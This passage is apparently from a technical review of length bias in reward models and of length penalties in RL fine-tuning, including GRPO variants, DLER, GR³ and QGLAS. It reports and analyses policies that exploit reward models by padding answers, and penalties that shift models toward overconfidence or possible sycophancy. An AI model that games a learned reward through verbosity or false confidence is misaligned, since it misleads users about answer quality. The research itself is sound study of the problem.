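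Li and colleagues' method acts on the reward model's internal features. It uses mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity provides about another and is zero only when the two are independent. Unlike correlation, mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships, and it works for non-numerical properties, such as whether an answer flatters the user.

Let H be the reward model's final features for both answers in a pair, and let b be a fact about the pair, such as which answer is longer. A second network q learns to predict b from H. The reward model then minimizes

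Bradley–Terry loss + λ · [ average of log q(b_i|H_i) − average of log q(b_j|H_i) ],

where the first average matches each pair with its own b, and the second matches it with the b of every pair in the batch. If the features reveal which answer is longer, q does better on the true matches than on the mixed ones, and the bracket is positive. Training pushes it towards zero while q keeps learning to find what remains. (The paper prints the bracket with a minus sign, which would reward the model for encoding length, but the surrounding text makes the intention clear.)

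If q is good enough, the bracketed expression is an upper bound on the mutual information between H and b. The preference prediction depends only on H, so it can't contain more information about b than H does. Because b describes a pair of answers to one prompt, the method targets bias within prompts, which a correlation over the whole batch can miss.

If the method fully succeeded, its predictions would be independent of which answer is longer, so it would favour the longer and the shorter answer equally often. That would be an overcorrection if people really prefer longer answers slightly more often. In practice the correction was far weaker, as Li and colleagues reported that the correlation between length and score fell by only 12%. The theory covers curved relations, but that doesn't ensure a strong correction at the λ a developer uses.

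The correction that Fein and colleagues proposed in March 2026 works on a finished reward model. It relies on a probe, a simple model that reads one property, here length, from a network's features. If the score is w·h and the probe finds that length lies along the unit direction v, removing that direction gives

w·h − (w·v)(v·h).

The first term is the original score, and the second is the part that passes through the length direction. If v·h were exactly proportional to the number of tokens, removing that part would again be a length penalty, with α set by how strongly the score relies on the direction. It differs from a penalty to the extent that the direction encodes something else, such as a nonlinear function of length or the stylistic habits of long answers. In that case, removing the direction could also remove useful information.

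### Step-level reward models in mathematics

Reward models for mathematics often score each step of a solution. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, found that these process reward models also tend to give longer steps higher scores, even when the reasoning is the same. The researchers tested this by repeating steps or having another model rewrite them in more words.

Their corrected score for a step of ℓ tokens is

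r\* = r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ,

where r is the reward model's score, b comes from a small second network called the bias estimator, and c and α are constants. The last term is a plain length penalty. Training pushes b to correlate with step length, and random noise in the estimator's input makes it harder for b to learn whether the reasoning is correct. In the full method, the reward model and the estimator train together, with an extra loss that discourages the reward model's own correlation with length.

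The first two terms equal (r − c)·σ(b), so they scale the score's distance from c rather than simply subtracting a bias. If b rises with length, a long step gains from its length when its score is above c and loses when its score is below c. If b falls with length, the effects reverse. The loss squares the correlation, so it allows b to rise or fall with length.

The ablation tests the penalty and the estimator separately, which most papers on length bias do not do. For each problem, each method chose one of 16 solutions generated by Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the results averaged over two mathematics benchmarks.

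| Correction | Accuracy (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9 | 440 |
| Penalty | 58.2 | 398 |
| Estimator | 58.2 | 414 |
| Estimator and penalty | 60.1 | 315 |
| Estimator with joint training | 60.7 | 366 |
| Estimator with joint training, and penalty | 61.5 | 258 |

Neither the penalty nor the learned estimator helped much alone. They tied on accuracy, and the penalty shortened the chosen solutions more. Combining them raised accuracy by 2.2 points over no correction, more than the sum of their separate gains. Adding the penalty to the jointly trained model shortened solutions by a further 30% and raised accuracy by 0.8 points, so even the full method relies heavily on the plain penalty for brevity. The table reports the penalty alone at only one strength.

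Zheng and colleagues conclude that a length penalty alone can lower accuracy, citing a score of 43.2% with the penalty and 44.8% without correction on MATH500, one of their two benchmarks. But their main results list 44.8% for the same penalty, and only that number fits the reported average of 58.2%. The penalty probably left accuracy on MATH500 unchanged.

Eight of the 16 candidates were artificially lengthened copies of the other eight, so a method could shorten its choices considerably just by picking an original over its padded copy. The reductions in length would probably be smaller with ordinary sampling, which produces no such copies.

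In this setting, post-hoc calibration with locally weighted regression lowered accuracy, averaged over both benchmarks, from 57.9% to 54.3% with the Llama solutions, from 48.2% to 41.2% with those of MetaMath-Mistral-7B, and from 44.8% to 37.1% with those of MuggleMath-13B. (The paper prints the first of these averages as 47.2, which doesn't match its columns.) On MATH500 it even chose longer solutions than the uncorrected model in two of the three cases. One possible cause is that hard problems need longer steps and get lower scores. A curve fitted over all problems would then show scores falling with length, and the correction would raise the scores of long steps.

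The estimator and penalty can also correct an existing process reward model without retraining it. Across three such models and three sources of solutions, accuracy changed by −0.9 to +2.2 points, and the chosen solutions were always shorter.

### When a curve beats a straight line

Unlike a fixed penalty, a learned correction adjusts its strength to each reward model and can vary nonlinearly with length. The adjustment in strength seems to matter more.

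Zhao and colleagues tested the second directly by replacing FiMi-RM's small network with other functions of length. All of these results come from best-of-8 sampling with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Function of length | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 68.3 or 69.3 | 73.8 | 638 |
| Straight line | 71.7 | 75.3 | 501 |
| Polynomial | 67.1 | 71.5 | 722 |
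| Small network | 72.6 | 76.4 | 543 |

The paper gives two values for the uncorrected model, probably because of a typing error. The straight line achieved between 70% and 80% of the network's gain. The remaining 0.9 points are within the margin of error for a benchmark of 805 prompts. The polynomial, which can also bend, did worse than no correction, so flexibility also risks a bad fit.

Results from Huang and colleagues' regression support the same conclusion. Its curve gets straighter as f grows, because each local line is fitted to more of the data. For values of f from 0.1 to 1.0, the average gain on RewardBench stayed between 2.68 and 2.96 points and was slightly larger for the straighter curves.

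Length bias can be clearly nonlinear. In the reward model of Zhao and colleagues, the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly. Cai and colleagues, however, found a strong linear relation in reward models trained on OpenAssistant, where many answers run to several hundred tokens. The shape of the relation may therefore depend on the training data. Zhao and colleagues used Anthropic dialogues, which have short answers, so their reward model was trained on few long ones.

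How well a straight line fits the bias depends on where the answer lengths fall relative to the bend. Suppose the bias adds 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that. The best straight line accounts for 80% of the variance in the bias if lengths are spread evenly from 50 to 150 tokens, but about 21% if they are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. FiMi-RM's best-of-8 answers averaged 125 tokens, close to the bend, which may be why the straight line did so well there.

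Only differences between answers to the same prompt affect training. If all the answers to a prompt have fewer than 100 tokens, a linear penalty with α = 0.01 exactly cancels the length bias between them. If they all have more, the right α is zero. A linear penalty therefore fails only when some answers to a prompt are shorter than 100 tokens and others are longer, or when the same α is used for both kinds of prompt.

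A curved correction should therefore matter most for a policy that gives one-line replies to some prompts and several paragraphs to others. Even then, a developer could first try a penalty that stops growing at the bend, α · min(|y|, 100), which needs only one more setting than the plain penalty. Zhao and colleagues did not test this penalty, although the shape of their curve is a reason to try it.

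## Plain cut-offs and redesigned length penalties in reinforcement learning

Since 2025, researchers have tried many length penalties in reinforcement learning besides those that level off. Some compare an answer's length with that of other answers to the same prompt, some apply only to correct answers, and some multiply the reward instead of subtracting from it. The simplest rule is a cut-off, or truncation, which gives no reward to any answer longer than a fixed number of tokens. Most tests of whether more elaborate rules beat it use mathematics problems, where a program can check the final answer and extra length mostly just adds computation. In chat, a learned reward model scores the answers, and length can also distort the scores.

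### How GRPO treats an answer that is too long

GRPO's advantage A_i, introduced earlier, is answer i's reward minus its group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A group often has 8 or 16 answers. For each token, GRPO maximizes

min( s·A_i, clip(s, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i ),

where s is the token's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. The clip keeps s between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer stops contributing to the update once it has become 20% more likely.

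For math problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If 12 answers in a group of 16 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

Now suppose that 8 of the 12 correct answers exceed the token limit. Truncation sets their reward to zero, so only 4 of the 16 answers get a nonzero reward. Those four get an advantage of 1.73, and the other twelve get −0.58. The advantage of the eight long correct answers falls from 0.58 to −0.58, so training discourages them as strongly as the wrong ones.

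The table shows several alternatives. R is the task reward, ℓ is the answer's length, ℓ̄ and s_ℓ are the mean and standard deviation of length in the group, and L is a token limit.

| Rule | Reward |
|---|---|
| Truncation | R if ℓ ≤ L, otherwise 0 |
| DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO | R plus a term that is 0 up to L − C, then falls in a straight line to −1 at L and stays there |
| Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from Moonshot AI | R + λ·[0.5 − (ℓ − shortest)/(longest − shortest)], with wrong answers receiving the term only if it is negative |
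| Correct-only penalty of Arora and Zanette | R − α·σ((ℓ − ℓ̄)/s_ℓ) if correct, otherwise R |
| LASER | R + 0.5 if the answer is correct and ℓ ≤ L, otherwise R |
| GR³ | R / (1 + α·ℓ/ℓ̄) |

*Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces LASER, which still rewards long correct answers, but less than short ones. The paper compares LASER with truncation on four mathematics benchmarks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1. A variant, LASER-D, adjusts the target length to the difficulty of the problem.

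| Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 1.5B model | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 56.9 | 10,177 |
| Truncation at 8,192 tokens | 55.3 | 2,915 |
| Truncation at 4,096 tokens | 49.4 | 1,646 |
| Correct-only penalty, best of four strengths | 55.1 | 3,402 |
| LASER, target of 2,048 tokens | 57.1 | 2,895 |
| LASER-D, lower bound of 4,096 tokens | 60.3 | 3,520 |

Truncation did slightly better than the correct-only penalty and produced shorter answers, but LASER beat truncation by 1.8 points at the same length. Truncation reduced accuracy mainly on hard problems. On AIME, a competition for strong high school students, accuracy dropped from 28.9% to 24.8% with the 8,192-token limit. More than 75% of AIME answers exceeded that limit, compared with 15% on the easier MATH500.

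### Repairing the optimizer instead of the penalty

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, blame the optimizer for these losses. They kept truncation and changed three things in GRPO.

The first change is to divide by the standard deviation of rewards over the whole batch of prompts instead of each group, after subtracting the group's mean reward as before. Under GRPO, a lone success among 16 answers counts 3.9 times as much as a success in a group where half the answers are correct, compared with 1.9 times under batch-wise division. The smaller weight matters with truncation because a correct answer a few tokens over the limit gets no reward, so luck partly decides which answers count as lone successes.

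Their explanation is that truncation raises the variance of the rewards and so biases the advantages. They report an average variance of 0.29 with a limit of 16,000 tokens and 0.40 with a limit of 4,000. It is unclear what these figures measure, since the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 cannot exceed about 0.25. GRPO's advantages have a variance of 1 in a group with mixed rewards and 0 in a uniform one, so 0.40 may mean only that 40% of the groups were mixed. The experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model is better evidence than this explanation. Batch-wise division raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by around 3 points at about the same length.

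The second change raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. About 1% of tokens hit the clipping limits, and many of them were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Clipping them made the policy's choices too similar, so it explored less.

The third change discards groups whose answers all have the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch is full. Early in training, all 16 answers scored zero on almost half of the prompts, mostly because they exceeded the token limit. Later, all 16 were correct on nearly 40% of the prompts. Without this filter, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000.

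The full recipe made both DeepSeek models' answers much shorter without reducing their accuracy. The accuracies below are averages over the paper's five mathematics benchmarks. LASER-DE is a released model trained with a variant of LASER-D.

| Liu, Dong and colleagues | 1.5B: accuracy (%) | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: accuracy (%) | 7B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.7 | 10,499 | 68.0 | 7,747 |
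| LASER-DE | 54.6 | 4,882 | 67.9 | 3,209 |
| DLER | 56.7 | 2,466 | 69.7 | 2,405 |

A second experiment is a better test of the penalty itself. It combined the repaired optimizer with truncation, LASER, a cosine-shaped penalty, and a penalty built around a token budget. The resulting 7B models all lay along roughly the same accuracy–length front, so the choice of penalty changed answer length but did not improve the trade-off. Truncation also took the least compute to train with, because generation can stop at the limit. The experiment covers one model and three mathematics benchmarks, and includes neither GR³ nor the Kimi term.

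On a stronger model, an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron, the truncation recipe cut the average answer from 5,996 to 2,735 tokens but also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 66.4% to 63.5%. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to public training data that was too easy for the model. Merging part of the weight changes back into the original model restored the accuracy and raised the average length to 3,237 tokens.

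A follow-up simplifies the optimizer further. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, start from the basic policy gradient, which averages

R(y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

over the sampled answers. With truncation, R is 1 for a correct answer within the limit and 0 for everything else. The zero terms vanish, leaving the gradient of ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own short, correct answers. To reach this form, they drop the KL penalty, the division by the standard deviation and the subtraction of the mean.

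With a 3,500-token limit, their method raised the 1.5B model's average accuracy from 59.0% to 59.9% and cut answers from 10,178 to 2,186 tokens. On the 7B model, accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8% and length from 8,199 to 2,454 tokens. ThinkPrune, which uses truncation inside GRPO, was less accurate and produced longer answers on both models, with 56.8% at 2,806 tokens on the 1.5B and 69.7% at 4,188 tokens on the 7B. Because both methods use a truncation reward, this difference supports the view that the optimizer matters more than the penalty. DLER is not among the baselines, so it is unclear whether the simpler method is also better than DLER's three repairs.

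How the loss averages over tokens was critical. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues divided each answer's update by its own length, as the original GRPO loss does, length and accuracy fell almost to zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of the longest answer in the batch prevented this. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) includes GRPO's and DAPO's averaging as baselines without a penalty.

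### Multiplying the reward

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reaches the opposite conclusion about penalties. In its experiments, every additive penalty shortened answers quickly but lowered the task reward. The paper's explanation is that a policy can raise its reward through an additive length term without solving the problem.

GR³ avoids this by multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks with length, so a wrong answer earns zero at any length. With α at 0.33, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75, while one that is half as long earns 0.86 and one that is twice as long earns 0.60. When rewards are 0 or 1, this is the same as applying an additive penalty only to correct answers, so multiplying adds something new only when rewards are graded.

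GR³ also divides by the group's mean length instead of its standard deviation, s_ℓ. This matters on easy problems, where answers tend to have similar lengths. There s_ℓ is small, so Arora and Zanette's correct-only penalty treats a slightly longer answer as an extreme one. In the GR³ paper's tests, that penalty kept AIME accuracy at about 41% but lowered MATH500 accuracy to 76.0% at one strength and 60.5% at another. The paper reports no scores for the Kimi k1.5 term because it made training collapse.

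GR³ uses a short calibration run to set α, the strength of its length penalty. The aim is to find the largest α at which an answer with the group's highest reward and average length almost never gets a negative advantage. No α can guarantee this when all the answers in a group have the highest reward, so GR³ filters out such groups, as does DLER's third repair.

The paper's main comparison with truncation uses the 1.5B DeepSeek model after 800 training steps. The three results marked with an asterisk in the table are from the paper's other experiments and may come from a different point in training.

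| 1.5B model | AIME 2024 (%) | Tokens | MATH500 (%) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training* | 30.0 | 16,531 | 83.9 | 5,399 |
| GRPO, no length term | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Truncation, 4k limit | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Truncation, 8k limit | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |
| GR³, α = 1* | 34.9 | 6,316 | 83.0 | 848 |
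| DLER, released model* | 34.3 | 3,839 | 87.2 | 1,783 |

At its chosen penalty strength, GR³ scored 3 points higher than GRPO on AIME with answers a third shorter. It also scored 11.5 points higher than truncation at 4,000 tokens, but truncation's answers were less than half as long. Most of GR³'s advantage over truncation on AIME disappears when a stronger penalty brings its answers to a similar length. With α at 1, GR³ scored 34.9% at 6,316 tokens, while truncation scored 34.8% at 6,684.

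These truncation runs follow ThinkPrune and do not use DLER's repairs. DLER appears only as a finished model, which its developers trained with a 4,000-token limit. It scored about as well as the strong version of GR³ on AIME, with answers 39% shorter, and much higher on MATH500. GR³ at α = 0.33 scored much higher than DLER on AIME but used more than twice as many tokens. A fair test would train the DLER recipe with limits of perhaps 8,000 and 12,000 tokens and compare its trade-off between accuracy and length with that of GR³.

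The same gap appears at 7B, where DLER scored 49.5% on AIME at 3,272 tokens and GR³ scored 60.1% at 7,923. The DLER paper had reported 55.6% for its 7B model at almost the same length, so differences between evaluations are also large enough to affect this comparison.

For mathematics, then, the evidence favors DLER when answers must be very short and GR³ when there is room for longer reasoning. Neither paper refutes the other, because they test different parts of the front.

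### Chat with a learned reward

In chat, a plain cut-off limits how much a model can gain by padding its answers, but it does not remove the incentive to pad. If a reward model adds 0.01 per token and the limit is 800 tokens, a padded answer of 790 tokens still scores 4.9 more than an equally good one of 300. The mathematics papers do not test cut-offs with a learned reward, and the argument for dropping the KL penalty in on-policy fine-tuning depends on correctness being checkable. The closest chat experiment is the 2023 test described earlier, in which PPO discarded outputs above a threshold and training failed on two of three data sets.

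GR³'s chat experiments bear more directly on verbosity. They start from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B without thinking mode and use an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. The reward is

R(x,y) = σ( r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref) ),

where r is the reward model's raw score and y_ref a reference answer. This keeps R between 0 and 1, which the multiplication needs, since a negative reward would turn the penalty into a bonus.

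| *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, chat | Arena-Hard, raw | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
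| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

GR³ matched or beat ordinary GRPO's score on Arena-Hard, which was not corrected for length, with answers little more than half as long. This is strong evidence that ordinary GRPO was exploiting length. The policy can apparently get almost all the improvement available from the reward while keeping its answers close to their original length.

It is much weaker evidence for multiplying. GR³'s only opponents in this table are the starting model and GRPO without any length control. The chat experiments also use an α of 0.00133, about 250 times smaller than in mathematics. With so small an α, the GR³ reward is almost exactly

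R − α·R·ℓ/ℓ̄.

If the answers to a prompt have similar rewards, the R in the second term hardly varies, so GR³ is close to a plain length penalty of α·R/ℓ̄ per token. This penalty differs from a fixed one mainly in being smaller per token on prompts that get long answers.

The sigmoid may also explain why answers under GR³ first grew and later shrank, which the paper credits to GR³'s design. When an answer's raw score equals the reference's, one more point of raw score adds 0.23 to R, while doubling an average-length answer lowers R by about 0.0007. When the raw score is already 7 points ahead, one more point adds only 0.0006, and doubling the length lowers R by 0.0013. The penalty therefore becomes stronger relative to the reward for quality as the policy improves. A tuned additive penalty on the same reward would have this property too, but the experiment doesn't include one as a control.

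An appendix reports a test in chat of an additive version, which applies the same penalty only to answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. At every threshold tried, the task reward was lower than with GRPO and the answers were shorter than the base model's. The paper attributes this to the sudden change at the threshold. But for an answer with a reward above 0.5, this penalty is at most twice GR³'s. If such a small change in strength makes the answers too short, the additive version probably needed its own, smaller coefficient.

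A later study tested GR³ at several strengths and found that it lowered quality. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* proposes QGLAS, which calculates each advantage from quality alone, then adds a bonus only to above-average answers that are shorter than the other above-average ones. The bonus is larger when those answers are similar in quality. Length can therefore never turn a positive advantage negative. The table compares the methods at similar lengths, with scores averaged over one instruction-following benchmark and two chat benchmarks. The token counts include the models' reasoning.

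| | Qwen3-4B: score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash (30B): score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| Length control from Nemotron 3 Nano | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

GR³ lost about a quarter to a third of the gain from training when it shortened answers by a third. Part of this loss came from reversed advantages, and setting them to zero raised the share of the gain retained on Qwen3-4B from 75.5% to 86.8%. These runs used an α of 0.3, far above the 0.00133 in GR³'s own chat experiments. The optimizer in these runs does not divide by the group's standard deviation, so a tiny α would have had little effect. How much of the gain GR³ loses may therefore depend partly on the optimizer, as it did for truncation in DLER.

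None of the methods in the table is a plain penalty. The closest is an ablation of QGLAS that adds the length term to every answer's reward, in both directions. It scored 27.4 at 2,895 tokens on Qwen3-4B, below all three redesigned rules. Its strength was set so that its answers matched theirs in length, but it still adapted to each group's rewards. This is evidence against simple additive terms, but a fixed per-token penalty with a search over α could behave differently.

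### Length control in larger models

Reports on released models show that developers use length terms, but give little evidence on whether simpler ones would be enough. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model with about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. In its RLHF stage, a 235-billion-parameter model judges pairs of answers and scores each from 1 to 5. Training then adjusts the reward for length, treating the reasoning and the final answer separately. For each, the shortest in a group of 16 gets a weight of 1, the longest gets 0, and the others are scaled linearly between them by length. Training subtracts the group's average weight from each weight and adds half the result to the reward. The shortest reasoning and the shortest answer can each add a further 0.5 to the reward, but only if the response is in roughly the top fifth of its group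 for quality.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy. The report does not ablate the length term or test a simpler penalty. Most of the growth the term had to stop was in the reasoning, which the judge never saw, so this was largely a different problem from a reward model that favors long answers. The rule also has the weakness that if all 16 answers have between 500 and 510 tokens, the longest still loses as much as if it were ten times as long as the shortest.

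In the same model's training on checkable tasks, NVIDIA used overlong filtering, which excludes answers that hit the 49,000-token limit from the update. Truncation as a penalty instead counts those answers as failures. NVIDIA found that the filtering improved results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), users of the Nemotron 3 models can also set a budget for reasoning tokens. When the budget runs out, the model answers from the reasoning it has completed.

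In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent (2025) trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on mathematics, science and chat together. They used two length penalties for chat. One has the same shape as DAPO's and applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning before it. The other applies to answers longer than 1,024 tokens and subtracts 0.0005 for each token of the whole answer, up to about 4,096 tokens. Within that range it is a plain length penalty, except that it begins with a jump from 0 at 1,024 tokens to 0.51 at 1,025, on a reward scale from −5 to 5.

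In their ablation on the 8B model, the answers grew rapidly without these terms, while the reasoning stayed about the same length. With the terms, both grew together and the answers were shorter. They report only lengths for this ablation, so it doesn't show whether the terms improved the answers. A policy can also avoid the first term by reasoning for longer, which lengthens the whole output.

Other recent recipes relax the length penalty on hard problems. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) combines a length budget for each problem with a penalty that depends on how many answers in the group are fully correct. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), which trains an agent to judge code, penalizes an answer only if it scores at least 0.9 and is long for its group, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top score. A comparison run in which the penalty was always active cut the median response from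 17,200 to 12,900 tokens but lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. This result favors a selective penalty, at least for tasks that reward exploration.

There is little evidence on redesigned penalties for models of around 30 billion parameters. The QGLAS study trained GLM-4.7-Flash only once per method. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with LASER-DE and compared it only with the original model, which was 1.1 points more accurate but gave answers 61% longer. None of these studies compares a dedicated fix with a tuned per-token penalty on a model of this size or larger.

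## Side effects of removing length from the reward

The comparisons so far evaluate fixes by answer length and quality. But a policy that can no longer increase its reward through length may do so through other features that reward models score highly even though they don't improve an answer, such as a confident tone. *Reward Bias Substitution* uses its title as the term for a correction that reduces one bias but shifts another unwanted feature without improving the answers.

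### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts, using rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They subtracted a plain length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the reward and ran each setting with four random seeds. Each of the 12 runs lasted 600 steps, with four answers per prompt, a limit of 256 tokens per answer and β = 0.02.

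They then asked each policy 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had it state how likely each answer was to be correct. They also gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and tested for sycophancy by challenging its answers to another set of questions.

| *Reward Bias Substitution* | Before training | No penalty | 4 per 100 tokens | 8 per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
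| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers dropped when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

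With the strongest penalty, the policy was wrong more often, slightly more confident, and worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes. MMLU accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that benchmark would have missed them. Sycophancy showed no significant trend.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the strongest one. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 extra points and higher confidence for only 4, although the paper describes the result as overconfidence. The researchers did not count refusals, which would probably lower accuracy here without being factual errors.

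The size of the loss is uncertain because the 95% interval for the TriviaQA accuracy of 0.41 runs from 0.29 to 0.52. With 1,000 questions per run, sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so most of the interval's width must come from differences between the four seeds.

### Why a length penalty changes other features

Reward models favor confident answers. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before some answers and left others as direct statements. All five of their reward models, including the one in the GRPO experiment, preferred wrong answers without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The hedge also makes an answer longer. If it adds about ten tokens, the strongest length penalty subtracts 0.8 points from the reward.

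The GRPO experiment doesn't show that the policy sought out the reward for confidence, because a length penalty can raise confidence without any such reward. Let f be any feature of an answer that can be expressed as a number. Differentiating its average under the optimal policy gives

d(average f)/dα = −Cov(f, |y|)/β,

where the covariance is over the policy's own answers to one prompt. If f is length, this is the earlier formula for how fast answers shorten. If longer answers tend to hedge more, confidence has a negative covariance with length, and a higher α raises confidence. If longer answers are more often correct, a higher α lowers accuracy.

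A length penalty moves the policy towards its shorter answers, along with whatever else those answers have in common. Any dedicated fix that amounts to subtracting a length term would do the same. Distinguishing this effect from a true shift in what the policy exploits would require checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that state more confidence, using the trained policy's own answers and holding length fixed. The researchers propose this test but did not run it.

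One analysis of existing data tested for a link between length and sycophancy. Eight language models had answered posts by Reddit users who asked whether they had behaved badly, and the analysis kept only posts where other users blamed the poster. Among 14,375 answers, those that endorsed the poster's behavior were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that didn't, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsement. But separate one-word verdicts from the same models had no reliable relation to length, and sycophancy didn't clearly rise in the GRPO runs.

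### Would a smaller penalty avoid the harm?

The GRPO experiment had little length exploitation to correct. Without a penalty, answers grew by only 12 tokens, partly because training cut them off at 256 tokens. A penalty of 4 already made answers shorter than before training, and interpolation suggests that a penalty of about 3 would have kept them at their original length.

Both penalties also look too strong for this reward model. In the paper's other experiment, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.134 with length among answers to the same prompt. Assuming that lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, the starting formula for α gives a penalty of 8 per 100 tokens only if rewards have a standard deviation of about 30 points, and a penalty of 4 only if it is about 15. Both values are large compared with the average gaps between chosen and rejected answers given earlier, 2.8 and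 10.7 points. The calculation is rough because the correlation comes from a different policy and different prompts.

The loss in accuracy also grew faster than the reduction in length. The weaker penalty shortened responses by 16 tokens and lowered TriviaQA accuracy by 4 points, which is within the margin of error. The stronger one shortened them by 34 tokens and lowered accuracy by 15 points. The researchers treat the weaker penalty's result as an early stage of the same harm, which four seeds were too few to confirm. The result is equally consistent with a tuned penalty doing almost no damage, and they tried no penalty values between 0 and 4.

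Such a large loss of accuracy seems atypical. Dong and colleagues' penalty shortened an 8-billion-parameter model's answers by 42%, compared with 17% here, but the model's TruthfulQA and GSM8K scores each fell by only about 2 points. In Huang and colleagues' DPO experiments, penalized policies scored higher on a set of eight benchmarks than unpenalized ones. These results suggest that the loss of accuracy is not a general effect. Neither study measured confidence, so it is unclear whether larger models also become overconfident.

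### Two dedicated fixes under the same test

*Reward Bias Substitution* also retests two reward models, one corrected with Huang and colleagues' calibration curve and the other with Fein and colleagues' probe. Calibration almost removed the correlation between reward and length across all answers, but the average correlation within prompts grew slightly. An invented example, with a straight line in place of the method's fitted curve, shows how both can happen.

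| Invented example | Tokens | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question, short answer | 50 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Factual question, long answer | 250 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Essay request, short answer | 450 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Essay request, long answer | 650 | 6.0 | −0.5 |

In an example with two prompts and two answers to each, the original reward has no length bias, because both answers to a prompt get the same score. But one prompt asks for an essay, and essays are longer and score higher, so across all four answers the reward appears to rise by 0.01 per token. Subtracting that slope brings the pooled correlation to zero, but it also puts the shorter answer to each prompt 2 points ahead. The policy learns from these differences between answers to the same prompt, so it learns to favor shorter answers for no good reason.

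For the retest, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, once before correction and once after. The win rates below are for the answers selected after correction against those selected before, so 50% means no change in quality.

| *Reward Bias Substitution*, AlpacaEval | Within-prompt correlation, uncorrected | With calibration | With the probe | Length-controlled win rate (%), calibration | Length-controlled win rate (%), probe |
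|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older model) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4 | 54.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7 | 46.2 |
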